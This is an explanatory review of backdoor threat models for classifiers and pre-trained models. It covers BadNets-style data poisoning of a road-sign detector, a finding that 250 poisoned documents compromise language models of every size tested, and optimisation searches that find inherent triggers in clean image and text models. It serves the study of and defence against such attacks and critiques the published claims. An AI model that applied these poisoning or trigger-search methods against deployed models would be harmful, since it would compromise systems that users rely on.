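# Threat models for backdoor attacks on pre-trained models: using a clean model and a few inputs, or attacking its training

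## What a backdoor attack is and what a threat model specifies

A backdoor makes a machine-learning model give an output that an attacker wants whenever the input contains a certain trigger, such as a small sticker in a photograph or an odd word in a film review. The model works as usual on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Most researchers assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by tampering with the model's training data, training procedure or finished weights. Some instead consider an attacker who changes nothing, but who has a clean model (one trained normally on untampered data) and a few inputs, and looks for triggers that the model already responds to.

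### Classifiers and pre-trained models

Much of this work concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. An image classifier for road signs takes a photograph and returns a probability for each class (stop sign, speed limit, warning sign), and the class with the highest probability is its answer. A text classifier does the same with words, and a common one labels film reviews "positive" or "negative".

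A classifier's output for a given input depends on its weights, which are numbers inside the model, often millions of them. To train the classifier, the developer collects correctly labelled examples, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the model's answers on those examples are close to the labels. The developer then measures accuracy on a validation set, which contains labelled examples that were not used in training. Because the weights are very hard to interpret, this accuracy is often the main evidence a user has that the model works.

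Training a model from scratch takes a lot of computation, so many users start from a pre-trained model, which another party has trained and released for others to use or adapt. They usually adapt it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. With image models, the user often keeps the early layers, which detect edges and simple shapes, and retrains only the last few. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) puts training from scratch at weeks of computation on many processors and adapting a pre-trained model at a few hours on one.

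Language models follow the same pattern on a larger scale. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer pre-trains a general model on data from across the internet, and other organisations fine-tune it or build products on it. The developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them on its own servers and let customers send inputs. That choice determines much of what an outsider can later do to the model.

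Using models trained by others has become much more common. The most popular repository Gu and colleagues could find in 2017 held 39 models. By December 2026, Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had more than 3 million public ones, and developers had built over 170,000 models on Qwen, a single family from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, that an organisation that takes a model from a vendor or an open repository often has little or no view of the original training data and pipeline.

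### BadNets and the stop sign

The standard example of a backdoor, a stop sign with a sticker on it, comes from Gu and colleagues. Vassilev and colleagues count Gu's attack as the first backdoor poisoning attack. The victim in the example is a user who pays someone else to train a road-sign detector for a car. The user chooses the network's design, sends it off, and accepts the returned weights if their accuracy on a private validation set is high enough.

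Gu and colleagues acted as the dishonest trainer, using a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes. They added a picture of a sticker, about the size of a Post-it note, to some of the stop signs and changed the label on those images to "speed limit". Then they trained the network on both the altered and the ordinary images. This is data poisoning, the adding or altering of training examples so that the trained model misbehaves.

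With a yellow square as the sticker, the finished network classified 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. On clean images its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network that they had trained honestly. They also went outside, put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They made sure no cars were about, and took the note off afterwards.)

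Average accuracy makes the attack look a little harder to detect than it was. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% when the sticker was a yellow square, and to 76.3% when it was a picture of a bomb. A user who compared each class's accuracy with that of a network trained without the backdoor would have had reason to be suspicious, but this user outsourced the training because they had no such network.

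Gu and colleagues explain how one network can do both jobs by picturing two networks side by side. One classifies signs, the other only detects the sticker, and a last step overrides the first network's answer whenever the second detects a sticker. The attacker cannot add a second network, because the user would notice the extra parts, so the poisoned training has to find weights that fit both functions into the one network the user asked for. Inside one of their backdoored networks, the researchers found groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was present, which is close to the two-network picture. These neurons were in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that extract visual features).

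They also tested a clean network on signs with a yellow square sticker, since a sticker covers part of a sign and might confuse any network. The clean network's average accuracy dropped from 90.0% to 82.0%. In a backdoored network trained to give stickered signs any wrong label, accuracy on those signs was 1.3%. Nearly all of the damage therefore came from the training, and a small part came from the sticker itself.

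In a second scenario, the user downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US sign network and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The backdoor survived but was much weaker. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker. A clean network retrained the same way scored slightly lower on clean Swedish signs, at 72.7%.

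### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

A few terms make such results comparable. The *trigger* is a fixed transformation of the input, such as adding a yellow square or inserting a word. The *target class* is the answer the attacker wants, here "speed limit". *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and the *attack success rate* is the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the target class. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write the two as probabilities over a test set. With $f$ for the model, $y$ for the correct label of input $x$, $T$ for the trigger and $t$ for the target class,

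$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = t].$$

Suppose the test set has 1,000 photographs, of which 300 show stop signs, and the model labels 900 correctly. Its clean accuracy is 90%. With the sticker on the 300 stop signs, the model classifies 270 of them as speed limit signs, 20 as stop signs and 10 as warning signs. The attack success rate is 270 out of 300, also 90%. The 10 "warning" answers are mistakes, but they do not count as successes because the attacker wanted the model to answer "speed limit".

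Neither number means much alone. A model that answers "speed limit" to everything has a perfect attack success rate, but no user would accept it. The attack success rate also depends on which inputs are counted. If 400 of the 1,000 photographs already show speed limits and the attacker puts the sticker on all 1,000, the rate would be about 40% even if the sticker had no effect. The formula above, read literally, includes those 400, but a fair test of the trigger leaves them out.

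*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers test backdoor defences, defines the attack success rate for a poisoned model. But one can compute the same ratio for a clean model by feeding it the same photographs with a sticker added.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Any claim that an attack is easy or that a defence works depends on those assumptions.

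*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines the two main versions of the aim. In a universal attack, the trigger sends inputs of every class to one target class. In a label-specific attack, the trigger sends inputs of one victim class to one target class. The stop-sign attack is label-specific, with stop signs as the victim class, so its 90.3% figure is not evidence of what the sticker would do to a warning sign.

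An attacker who supplies the model also wants the user to accept it. Gu and colleagues express this aim as a condition that the model's clean accuracy must reach the user's threshold, and they assume that the attacker cannot see the validation set the user will use to check it. An attacker who leaves a clean model unchanged meets this condition automatically.

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. These terms are used inconsistently, which can mislead readers. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for the US standards institute NIST, reserve "white-box" for an attacker who knows everything, including the training data. They would call someone who downloaded a model but never saw its training data a "gray-box" attacker, even though that person can read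 every weight.

What the attacker can change depends on which stage of the model's life cycle they can access. Five kinds of access cover most of the published work.

| Kind of access | Who might hold it | What they can change in the model | When they must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting inputs only | Any customer of a model that runs on the developer's servers | Nothing | While the model is in service |
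| Reading a clean model and holding a few inputs | Anyone who downloads a model with published weights | Nothing | After the release; the search for a trigger can take place on their own computer |
| Contributing training data | Someone whose web pages, photographs or uploads the developer collects | A part of the training data, and the weights only through it | Before the developer collects the data |
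| Controlling the training procedure | A company that trains models for clients, or an insider at the developer | Data, settings and resulting weights | During training |
| Altering and redistributing weights | Someone who uploads models to a repository, or breaks into a server that hosts them | The finished weights | After training and before the victim downloads the model |

In all five cases, the attacker must also get a triggered input to the deployed model. A backdoored sign detector does no harm until someone puts a trigger sticker on a stop sign. This step is sometimes easy. Reese and colleagues give the example of a poisoned system for detecting network intrusions, whose attackers generate the traffic it inspects and can include the trigger. A model that reads X-rays inside a hospital would be far harder to reach. For an attacker who only submits inputs or only reads a clean model,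 the triggered input is the entire intervention. The other attackers must deliver it after tampering, possibly months later, which may require quite different skills.

In the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks require control of both training data and test data, which would exclude any attacker who doesn't interfere with training. Tao and colleagues instead assume an attacker who has only a clean pre-trained model and a few input samples, and who exploits what they call a natural backdoor (more neutrally, an inherent backdoor).

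An attacker with one kind of access in the table may lack the kinds listed above it. Abad and colleagues describe an attacker who puts stickers on real stop signs and hopes that somebody will photograph them for a training set. This attacker may never see the model, does not choose the labels, and may not know who is training what. By contrast, an attacker who downloads a clean model can read all of its weights but cannot change the weights the victim uses.

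The blind contributor is not necessarily the weaker of the two. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (also called weights). In these experiments, 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size to a similar degree, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. An outsider could plausibly write 250 documents, but would still have to get them into the training data.

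The other kinds of access are also limited. A dishonest training company controls nearly everything about a model it trains, but it cannot control the models its clients train elsewhere. An attacker who alters published weights may not have the data used to train them.

By contrast, almost anyone can read a model whose weights are public. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's open models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Anyone who downloads a model can also alter it and upload the altered copy, but this achieves nothing unless other people mistake that copy for a good one. They might well have done so in 2017, when Gu and colleagues found a popular model whose file did not match its published digital fingerprint. They guessed that the model's author had updated the file and forgotten to update the fingerprint. None of the 24 comments on the model's page mentioned the mismatch.

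## When a clean model can be said to have a backdoor

In a 2022 preprint, Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by a trigger's effect on a model. A model has a backdoor, whether or not anyone tampered with its training, if some fixed change to its inputs makes it give the wrong class while a person would still classify the changed inputs correctly. *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, the version that Tao, Cheng and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2024, keeps the definition almost unchanged but calls such backdoors "inherent" instead of "natural".

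### The four properties

The definition requires functionality, exploitability, trigger uniformity and stability of human perception. Functionality means that the model is accurate on ordinary inputs. A trigger is exploitable if the model assigns triggered inputs to the class the attacker wants, and uniform if the same trigger works on most of the victim's inputs. Human perception is stable if people classify the input as they did before the trigger was added, even if they notice the trigger.

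In the formal version, $f$ is the model, $x$ an input and $y$ its correct label. The trigger is a function $g$ that takes an input and returns the altered input. The victim class is $y_v$ and the target class $y_t$. $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, a number close to zero when the model gives a label high probability and larger as that probability falls. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the inputs the model is meant for, and $f^{(h)}$ is an imaginary function that classifies as a human would. The conditions are

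$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\mathcal{L}(f(x),\,y)]\big| \le \eta \qquad \text{(functionality)}$$

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_v)}[\mathcal{L}(f(g(x)),\,y_t)]\big| \le \tau \qquad \text{(exploitability and uniformity)}$$

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\mathcal{L}(f^{(h)}(g(x)),\,f^{(h)}(x))]\big| \le \gamma \qquad \text{(stability of human perception)}$$

where $\eta$, $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are small thresholds. The second condition covers two properties because it is an average over the victim class, and the average can't be small unless the trigger works on most of that class. For a universal attack, the average runs over inputs of every class.

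The second condition is a little stricter than a high attack success rate. Suppose the loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the target class. If the loss on an input is below 0.69, the target class has more than half the probability, so the model predicts it. With $\tau = 0.07$, at most about a tenth of the inputs can have a loss above 0.69, so the attack success rate is at least about 90%. But a trigger that works on 90% of inputs can still have a large average loss if the model is very confident in other classes on the remaining 10%.

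The functionality condition is meant to exclude useless models, such as one that answers "speed limit" to everything. But it averages over all classes, so it can miss a model that is bad at only one. If a model with 1,000 classes always mistakes one kind of dog for another, its average loss hardly changes, and even a trigger that changes nothing counts as a label-specific backdoor. In practice, Reese and colleagues found it difficult to tell a backdoor from bad training when a network consistently misclassified one category.

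Tao and colleagues do not fix the thresholds, so whether a model "has a backdoor" depends on the thresholds one chooses. In their experiments, they accept a trigger if it is no larger than the trigger of the corresponding injected attack, and then report its attack success rate.

### Replacing the human judge with a distance

Nobody can write down $f^{(h)}$, and asking people about every candidate trigger during a search would take far too long. Tao and colleagues therefore replace the third condition with

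$$\Phi\big(h(g(x)),\,h(x)\big) \le \beta.$$

Here $h$ turns an input into a description of it, $\Phi$ measures the distance between two descriptions, and $\beta$ is the largest distance allowed. They call the set of possible descriptions the regulation space. In the simplest case, the description is the image itself and the distance is the number of pixels that differ. For a colour filter, which changes every pixel, they describe the image by its style, such as the mean and standard deviation of its pixel values.

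A small distance is meant to ensure that a person's judgement will not change, but the formula does not guarantee this. If $h$ gave every image the same description, all distances would be zero. A "trigger" that swapped every photograph for a picture of a speed-limit sign would then qualify, so every accurate sign classifier would have a backdoor. Nobody would choose such an $h$, but the choice of $h$, $\Phi$ and $\beta$ now replaces the human judge entirely, and the researcher makes it anew for each kind of trigger.

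This freedom let Tao and colleagues look for triggers that no earlier attack had used. They described images by their frequencies (roughly, how much fine and coarse detail they contain) and searched 20 clean models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. The triggers they found looked like raindrops or ripples on water and had an average attack success rate of 89.40%.

Their main classification, though, comes from 11 injected attacks on image models, which they sort by regulation space and distance. The distances are standard. $L_0$ is the number of changed values, $L_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and $L_\infty$ is the largest single change.

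In a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, a patch of 22 by 22 pixels that changes each pixel it covers by 200 has an $L_0$ size of 484, an $L_2$ size of 4,400 and an $L_\infty$ size of 200. A faint tint that changes every pixel by 5 has an $L_0$ size of 50,176, an $L_2$ size of 1,120 and an $L_\infty$ size of 5. A limit of 1,000 changed pixels would allow the patch and forbid the tint, while a limit of 10 on the largest change to any pixel would do the opposite.

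| Class | Space and distance | What the limit restricts | Injected attacks in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Pixels, $L_0$ | How many pixels change | A fixed patch; a patch that varies with the input; half of another image |
| II | Pixels, $L_2$ | The total change across the image | Slight warping; a string of text encoded as faint noise |
| III | Pixels, $L_\infty$ | The largest change to any pixel | A faint overlay; a simulated reflection in glass; faint stripes |
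| IV | Features, $L_2$ | The change in abstract features such as colour and texture | A photo filter; a sunrise tint |

Text triggers fall into three groups, depending on whether they change characters, words or syntax. Tao and colleagues count the changes for most of them. Counting changes does not work for attacks that rewrite the whole sentence in another style, so for those they suggest measuring fluency or counting grammatical errors.

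### Older attacks on clean models

Researchers knew how to fool clean classifiers well before 2022. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. The attacker has to compute a new alteration for each input. Reese and colleagues point out that a misclassification caused by an added patch could come from either a planted trigger or an adversarial example, since the two behave very similarly.

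Tao and colleagues distinguish a backdoor from a set of adversarial examples by uniformity, since a backdoor uses one trigger for many inputs. Their formal definition does not quite guarantee this, because $g$ may be any function. Some Class I attacks use a patch whose appearance and position vary with the input, and these count as one trigger because a fixed function computes the patch. A procedure that computes an adversarial example for each input is also a fixed function, so by the same reasoning most ordinary classifiers would have a backdoor. In practice, Tao and colleagues search only among fairly simple functions, so the distinction partly depends on how simple $g$ has to be.

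Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, removed the need to start again for each image. They looked for a single pattern $v$ to add to every image, with

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr\big[f(x+v) \ne f(x)\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The first condition keeps the pattern faint. The second requires it to change the label of all but a share $\delta$ of images. The tests used six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With a limit on the largest change to any pixel, the patterns changed the label of 78% to 94% of images that were not used to compute them.

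These perturbations have no target class, which is one of the differences Tao and colleagues rely on. However, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that most images ended up in a few "dominant labels" that nobody had chosen. The method can also use an $L_2$ limit, so Tao and colleagues are wrong to say that it only allows an $L_\infty$ limit. With an $L_2$ limit, the patterns in the 2016 paper changed 82% to 90% of labels.

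Adversarial patches are much closer to what Tao and colleagues describe. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used a conspicuous sticker, rather than an invisible change, to make a classifier report a chosen class. They optimised the sticker over many images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in new scenes. In their demonstration, a network identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence, but reported "toaster" with 99% confidence when they put the printed sticker next to the banana. The networks were ordinary ImageNet models that nobody had tampered with.

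This attack has all four properties. The networks were accurate, the sticker had a chosen target, the same sticker worked across images, and a person would still see a banana, with an odd sticker beside it. The attack is stricter than the definition, since the sticker has to work wherever it is placed. The attacker also had similar access to the model. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a defence against such patches, describes the 2017 attack as white-box.

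For text, the precedent is *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), in which Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched clean models for short strings of words that produce a chosen answer when added to any input. One of their tasks was to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Adding a single word in front of the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the "follows" pairs as contradictions. Some of the effective words were negations, which might well change the meaning for a human reader too, but one was a noun from sport, which pushed accuracy on those pairs below 1% on all three models tested.

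Label-specific attacks also had precedents. In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) computed faint patterns that cause images of one chosen class to be classified as another, with little effect on other classes. On two of their ImageNet networks, the patterns sent about 73% of images from the chosen class to the target, along with 14% to 17% of images from other classes. Tao and colleagues wrongly cite this paper as an example of an attack without a target label. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a dataset for testing models against patches, also mentions patches that redirect only certain classes.

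Inherent backdoors that use patches or inserted words are not new, although Tao and colleagues conclude that inherent backdoors are "a new attack vector". Their conference paper does not cite Brown and colleagues or Wallace and colleagues, though it cites PatchCleanser, tests it as a defence, and refers readers to an online supplement for more related work. Their contribution is to put warps, overlays, filters and patches under one definition, use the known injected attacks as a guide to what to look for, and search dozens of published clean models for all of them.

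### Half an image, and a single word

Two of their triggers show how well the bounded distance can replace a human judge. The first, the composite trigger, replaces half the image. It comes from an injected attack in which the attacker trains the model to classify a combination of, say, a car and an aeroplane as a cat. On 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, composite triggers had an average attack success rate of 99.95%, the highest of any type. Tao and colleagues say this is unsurprising, since half an image from another class is very likely to change the model's output.

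That explanation weakens the case for calling it a backdoor. A person shown half a car and half an aeroplane might answer with either, or with both. In one example from the paper, half of the trigger found in a clean model resembles part of an aeroplane. If the target is "aeroplane", the model is hardly making a mistake. In the injected version, by contrast, "cat" is wrong on any view of the picture. The composite trigger passes the distance test only because Tao and colleagues took $\beta$ from the injected attack, which also replaces half the image.

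A comparison with ordinary content would help to settle such cases. Brown and colleagues pasted a plain picture of a toaster into their test images, and it was much less effective than their sticker, so the sticker did not work simply by showing the classifier a toaster. Reese and colleagues describe a similar check with road signs, in which evaluators filled the patch with black, random noise or an unfamiliar sign. The optimised patches always did best. For a composite trigger, the equivalent would be half of an ordinary photograph of the target class. If that worked nearly as well as the trigger, the model would just be recognising what is in the picture.

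A defence experiment by Tao and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They retrained a model on the patch triggers found in it, which cut the success rate of patch triggers from 95% to 27% but left that of composite triggers at 100%. They suggest that composite triggers may not rely on the low-level features that the retraining removes.

A lower limit on the number of pixels would exclude the composite trigger, but pixel counts would still not be a good measure of what people see. In the road-sign tests, the largest background patch covered about 3.5% of the image, and Reese and colleagues say the model effectively treated it as the main sign.

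The second case is a film-review classifier that Tao and colleagues downloaded from a public repository. When they inserted one everyday word, the name of a food, into positive reviews, the model classified them as negative. A reader would probably think the word was a slip and still take the review as positive, so this trigger does far better than the composite one on human perception.

The model is easy to fool with this word, but the word's exact success rate is less clear. Tao and colleagues say that it makes the model misclassify 90% of all test samples in two collections of reviews, one of which has 25,000. Half of those 25,000 are negative, and a trigger for "negative" can't make the model wrong about them. The 90% may refer to positive reviews only. If it is instead the share of all reviews that the model calls negative, and the model calls nearly all the negative ones negative anyway,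 then the word flipped about 80% of the positive reviews.

Counting words has the same weakness as counting pixels, since inserting the single word "not" can reverse what a review says. Wallace and colleagues therefore barred opinion words from their search, which could otherwise return words like "amazing" that really are evidence of a positive review. Even with that restriction, three added words cut one model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. By contrast, one trigger that Tao and colleagues print, which makes a classifier label negative reviews as positive, includes words of praise. A reader would probably still see that the review is hostile, but the classifier is at least responding to relevant evidence.

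Wallace and colleagues' multi-word triggers have a different drawback. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a later project based on their work, points out that the search updates each word separately, so it tends to produce nonsense. Readers can easily notice nonsense, but the definition only requires that the trigger not change their opinion of whether a review is favourable, and nonsense rarely does.

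### Backdoor, trojan or vulnerability

Tao and colleagues defend the word "backdoor" by analogy with software. A flaw in a program is a vulnerability whether someone planted it or a programmer made a mistake, because an attacker can exploit it either way. They think the same should apply to models, and in their preprint they call natural backdoors "as dangerous as" injected ones.

The analogy supports the word "vulnerability" better than "backdoor". In software, a backdoor is normally a way in that somebody built on purpose. Even the conference paper's examples follow this usage, since it cites a study of software backdoors for planted flaws and a study of security vulnerabilities in Java programs for accidental ones. Machine-learning researchers had mostly used the word this way too. For example, the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) traces backdoors to poisoned training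 data.

Reese and colleagues usually call a backdoor a "trojan", but in their chapter on clean image models they call accidental backdoors "natural vulnerabilities" because, they argue, "trojan" implies an intent to manipulate the model. However, their report's executive summary and its chapter on language models both use the term "natural trojans".

Their definition is also different. They call one or more features of the input a natural vulnerability if altering them in a specific way changes the model's answer without changing the true class. Their example is a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An adversary could disguise a military base by building a pitch on it. The definition requires no target class and sets no limit on the size of the change. The true class must stay the same, which is close to the human-perception condition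 that Tao and colleagues found impractical. Someone therefore has to know the true class, and also has to list in advance the features worth checking. In a trial on satellite images, these included cloud cover and the hour of the day.

The disagreement is partly about facts, because Reese and colleagues do not find patches optimised against a model as dangerous as planted triggers. They compared small patches with planted triggers on road-sign models. The planted triggers nearly always worked, while no patch succeeded more than 80% of the time, except for those that had rediscovered a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues therefore treat planted triggers as a different class of attack, though they add that the weaker patches could still be a concern. Tao and colleagues report universal patches on clean CIFAR-10 models with an average success rate of 88%, and above 95% on some models. The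 experiments differ a lot, since the road-sign models had been hardened against adversarial examples and their images included effects such as rain and fog. "As dangerous" is probably too strong as a general claim, but it may be nearly true of an ordinary model that has not been hardened in this way.

A trigger's history does not always show clearly which kind it is. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) reports that a classifier with one planted trigger also responds to others, which an outsider can construct without knowing the original trigger or seeing the training data. Nobody planted these extra triggers, but the model was poisoned. The poisoning does seem to contribute to them, because when Tao and colleagues tried the same method on a clean ImageNet model, the resulting triggers worked only about 2% of the time.

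## What an attacker can do with a clean model and a few inputs

Tao and colleagues assume that the attacker has the clean pre-trained model and a few input samples, and changes neither the model nor its training data. The attacker therefore has to find a trigger that already works on the model.

### What the attacker needs

Tao and colleagues say only that the attacker has access to the model. But their search requires white-box access, because it uses the model's weights to calculate how small changes in the trigger would affect the output. It does not require the training data or any knowledge of how the developer trained the model.

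The samples have to suit the attack. An attacker who wants a model to misclassify stop signs needs photographs of stop signs, while a universal attack requires ordinary inputs of various classes. Suitable samples are easy to get for road signs or film reviews, but even a few hundred might be hard to obtain for a model that reads medical scans.

Searching for some triggers, such as a photo filter or a sunrise tint, also requires two additional networks. Tao and colleagues use an encoder, which turns an image into abstract features, and a decoder, which turns those features back into an image. An attacker can build both from a public dataset such as ImageNet and use them against models trained on other data, so the search takes more work but no further access to the victim.

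The study's tests add the trigger directly to stored images. This is realistic for a photograph someone uploads to a website, but less so for a road sign, where a sticker's apparent size and colour change as a car approaches. The success rates therefore apply to an attacker with fairly good control over what the deployed model receives.

### Searching for a trigger

The search is an optimisation with two aims, which are to reach the target class and to keep the change small. In the notation of the formal definition, and with two constants merged into one, Tao and colleagues look for

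$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f(g_\theta(x)),\,y_t\big) + \lambda\left(\frac{\Phi\big(h(g_\theta(x)),\,h(x)\big)}{\beta}\right)^{b}\,\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the trigger's parameters, such as which pixels it covers and their colours. The first term is the loss for the target class $y_t$. The second term penalises the size of the change. It divides the distance between the original and altered inputs by the limit $\beta$ and raises the result to a power $b$ greater than 1. With $b = 4$, the penalty would be $\lambda/16$ for a change of half the limit, $\lambda$ at the limit, and $16\lambda$ at twice the limit. The average is over the inputs the attacker holds.

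The attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the trigger, which is the reverse of training, where a developer adjusts the weights and keeps the examples fixed. The attacker wants to reach the target class while keeping the change to the input small. These aims usually conflict, since a bigger change makes the target class easier to reach.

Defenders use the same kind of search, which they call trigger inversion, to check a model for planted backdoors. A small trigger that reliably produces one particular output is a sign that somebody may have planted it. Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in their programme's detection contests. An attacker with a clean model can therefore use tools that researchers built and published for defence.

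With text, the search often returns negations, which change the correct answer. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), a thesis on fact-checking models, reports that negations were often the most potent single-word triggers. It proposes that the search also optimize a score from a second model that estimates how similar two sentences are in meaning.

### 315 triggers in 54 models

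Tao and colleagues ran their search on 54 downloaded models, 40 for images and 14 for text. They chose 20 image models at random from the 36 normally trained ImageNet models on the official site of PyTorch, a widely used software library, and another 20 from 32 CIFAR-10 models in two popular public repositories. Ten of the text models classify film reviews, and four sort news articles into four topics.

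The paper reports 315 inherent backdoors, with at least one in every model, counting only triggers no larger than their injected counterparts. It gives no minimum success rate for a trigger to count.

The total of 315 depends heavily on how much the researchers searched. On the image models they tried 11 types of trigger, with five or six random target classes for universal attacks and three to five random pairs of classes for label-specific ones. More targets would presumably have produced more triggers. It is more informative that every model had at least one. On CIFAR-10 this holds even without the dubious half-image triggers, because universal patches also worked on more than 75% of inputs for all 20 models. These are the best rates the search achieved on each model, so an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer may do worse.

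The number of models is uncertain. The conference paper reports 54, which matches 40 plus 14. The preprint by Tao and colleagues reports 56, although its description of the set-up also lists 40 and 14. The other two may be the "cyber-space models" that the preprint briefly mentions. But both versions report 315 backdoors, and the preprint says that every one of its 56 models had at least one, so dropping two models should have lowered the total. The figure of 56 may be a mistake, but either way it makes little difference to the result.

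The most striking example used a clean copy of VGG16, an image classifier from the PyTorch site. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture, about 22 by 22 pixels out of 224 by 224, made the model give the target class for 93.82% of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. Each class has only 50 of these images, so those that already showed the target added at most 0.1 percentage points to the figure.

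Short triggers also worked on the text models. On one model trained on a large collection of film reviews, a single word had a success rate of 84.78%. Four words were enough for rates above 94% on three models trained on a smaller collection. On the news classifiers, universal and label-specific triggers of two to six words worked more than 90% of the time. According to the paper's main text, all 14 models had triggers of no more than ten words with success rates above 80%. According to its appendix, this was true of "most" triggers for the film-review models. Both statements can be true if some models had weaker triggers as well as stronger ones.

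Tao and colleagues then ran three existing scanners on the downloaded models. Neural Cleanse found 24 inherent backdoors, ABS found 53, and Pixel, their own earlier tool, found 65. All of these were patches or similar triggers that change a limited number of pixels. The 315 also include faint noise across the whole image, overlays and filters. The scanners were not searching for these, which explains part of the gap. A fair comparison would use only the patches among the 315, but the paper does not give that number. Still, an attacker using only a published scanner would have had dozens of triggers to choose from.

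### How many inputs are "a few"

The number of inputs in the search varied a lot between types of model and trigger.

| Models | Number of models | Inputs for most triggers | Inputs for the two types whose pattern varies with the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 20 | 300 | 2,000 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 20 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Film reviews | 10 | 40 | Not searched |
| News articles | 4 | 80 | Not searched |

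"A few" fairly describes the number of inputs used to find most triggers. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a search that uses 300 images leaves out at least 700 of them, and a universal trigger has to work on those too. If the VGG16 patch came from the usual 300 images, the classes in the search account for at most 15,000 of the validation images. Even if the patch worked on all 15,000, it must also have worked on about 91% of the other 35,000, which belong to classes the attacker had no images of.

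The text searches need similarly few inputs. Tao and colleagues used 40 film reviews to find triggers, then tested the triggers on as many as 25,000 reviews. Anyone could copy 40 reviews from a website in a few minutes.

"A few inputs" poorly describes what the attacker needs for the two types of trigger whose pattern changes from image to image. For these, the search has to find a function that computes a patch for any given image, which probably explains why it needs more data. On CIFAR-10 it used 5,000 images, a tenth the size of the training set. Tao and colleagues defend this number by pointing out that injected attacks commonly use up to 10% of the training data. That is a reasonable basis for comparing the two kinds of attack, but it also means that this attacker needs about as much data as someone who poisons a training set.

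Label-specific attacks make the problem worse because the inputs have to come from the victim class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If the search for a label-specific trigger of this kind also used 5,000 images, an attacker targeting cats, for example, would need as many cat images as the developer had.

### Whether a smaller trigger is easier to exploit

Tao and colleagues compare the inherent VGG16 patch with one planted in a poisoned ImageNet model. The planted patch covered 4.6% of the image and the inherent one was about a fifth of that size, so they infer that the inherent patch is easier to exploit. In the preprint, they went further and called some clean models "even more vulnerable than trojaned models", because a smaller trigger is less noticeable. The conference version omits that phrase but keeps the inference about VGG16.

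The inference does not hold, because the attacker chose to train the poisoned model on a patch of about 48 by 48 pixels, and nothing in the example suggests that a smaller one would have failed. Nobody tried to make the planted patch small, whereas the search on the clean model penalises size at every step.

The rule for counting triggers adds to the problem. An inherent trigger counts only if it is no larger than its injected counterpart, so the counted triggers will always be smaller or equal, whatever clean models are like.

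A better test would run the same search on a clean model and on a poisoned copy with the same design, and compare the smallest triggers that reach a given success rate. The poisoned copy is unlikely to be safer, because it has the planted trigger and probably inherent ones too, and an attacker could use whichever was smaller.

Whether a trigger is "easier to exploit" also depends on more than its size. The VGG16 patch fails on about one image in 16, and the attacker has to accept whatever pattern the search returns. A poisoner can choose an innocent-looking trigger, such as a yellow sticky note, and train the model until it responds almost every time. But the poisoner first needs access to the model or its data, which is often the hardest part. So the example is good evidence that an inherent trigger can be small, but it doesn't settle which attack is easier.

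### Patch tests on road-sign models

Reese and colleagues provide a check from a different group of researchers, although their programme helped to fund the study by Tao and colleagues. The programme's own evaluators ran these tests for a different purpose, which was to find out whether clean models contain triggers that a scanner could mistake for planted ones.

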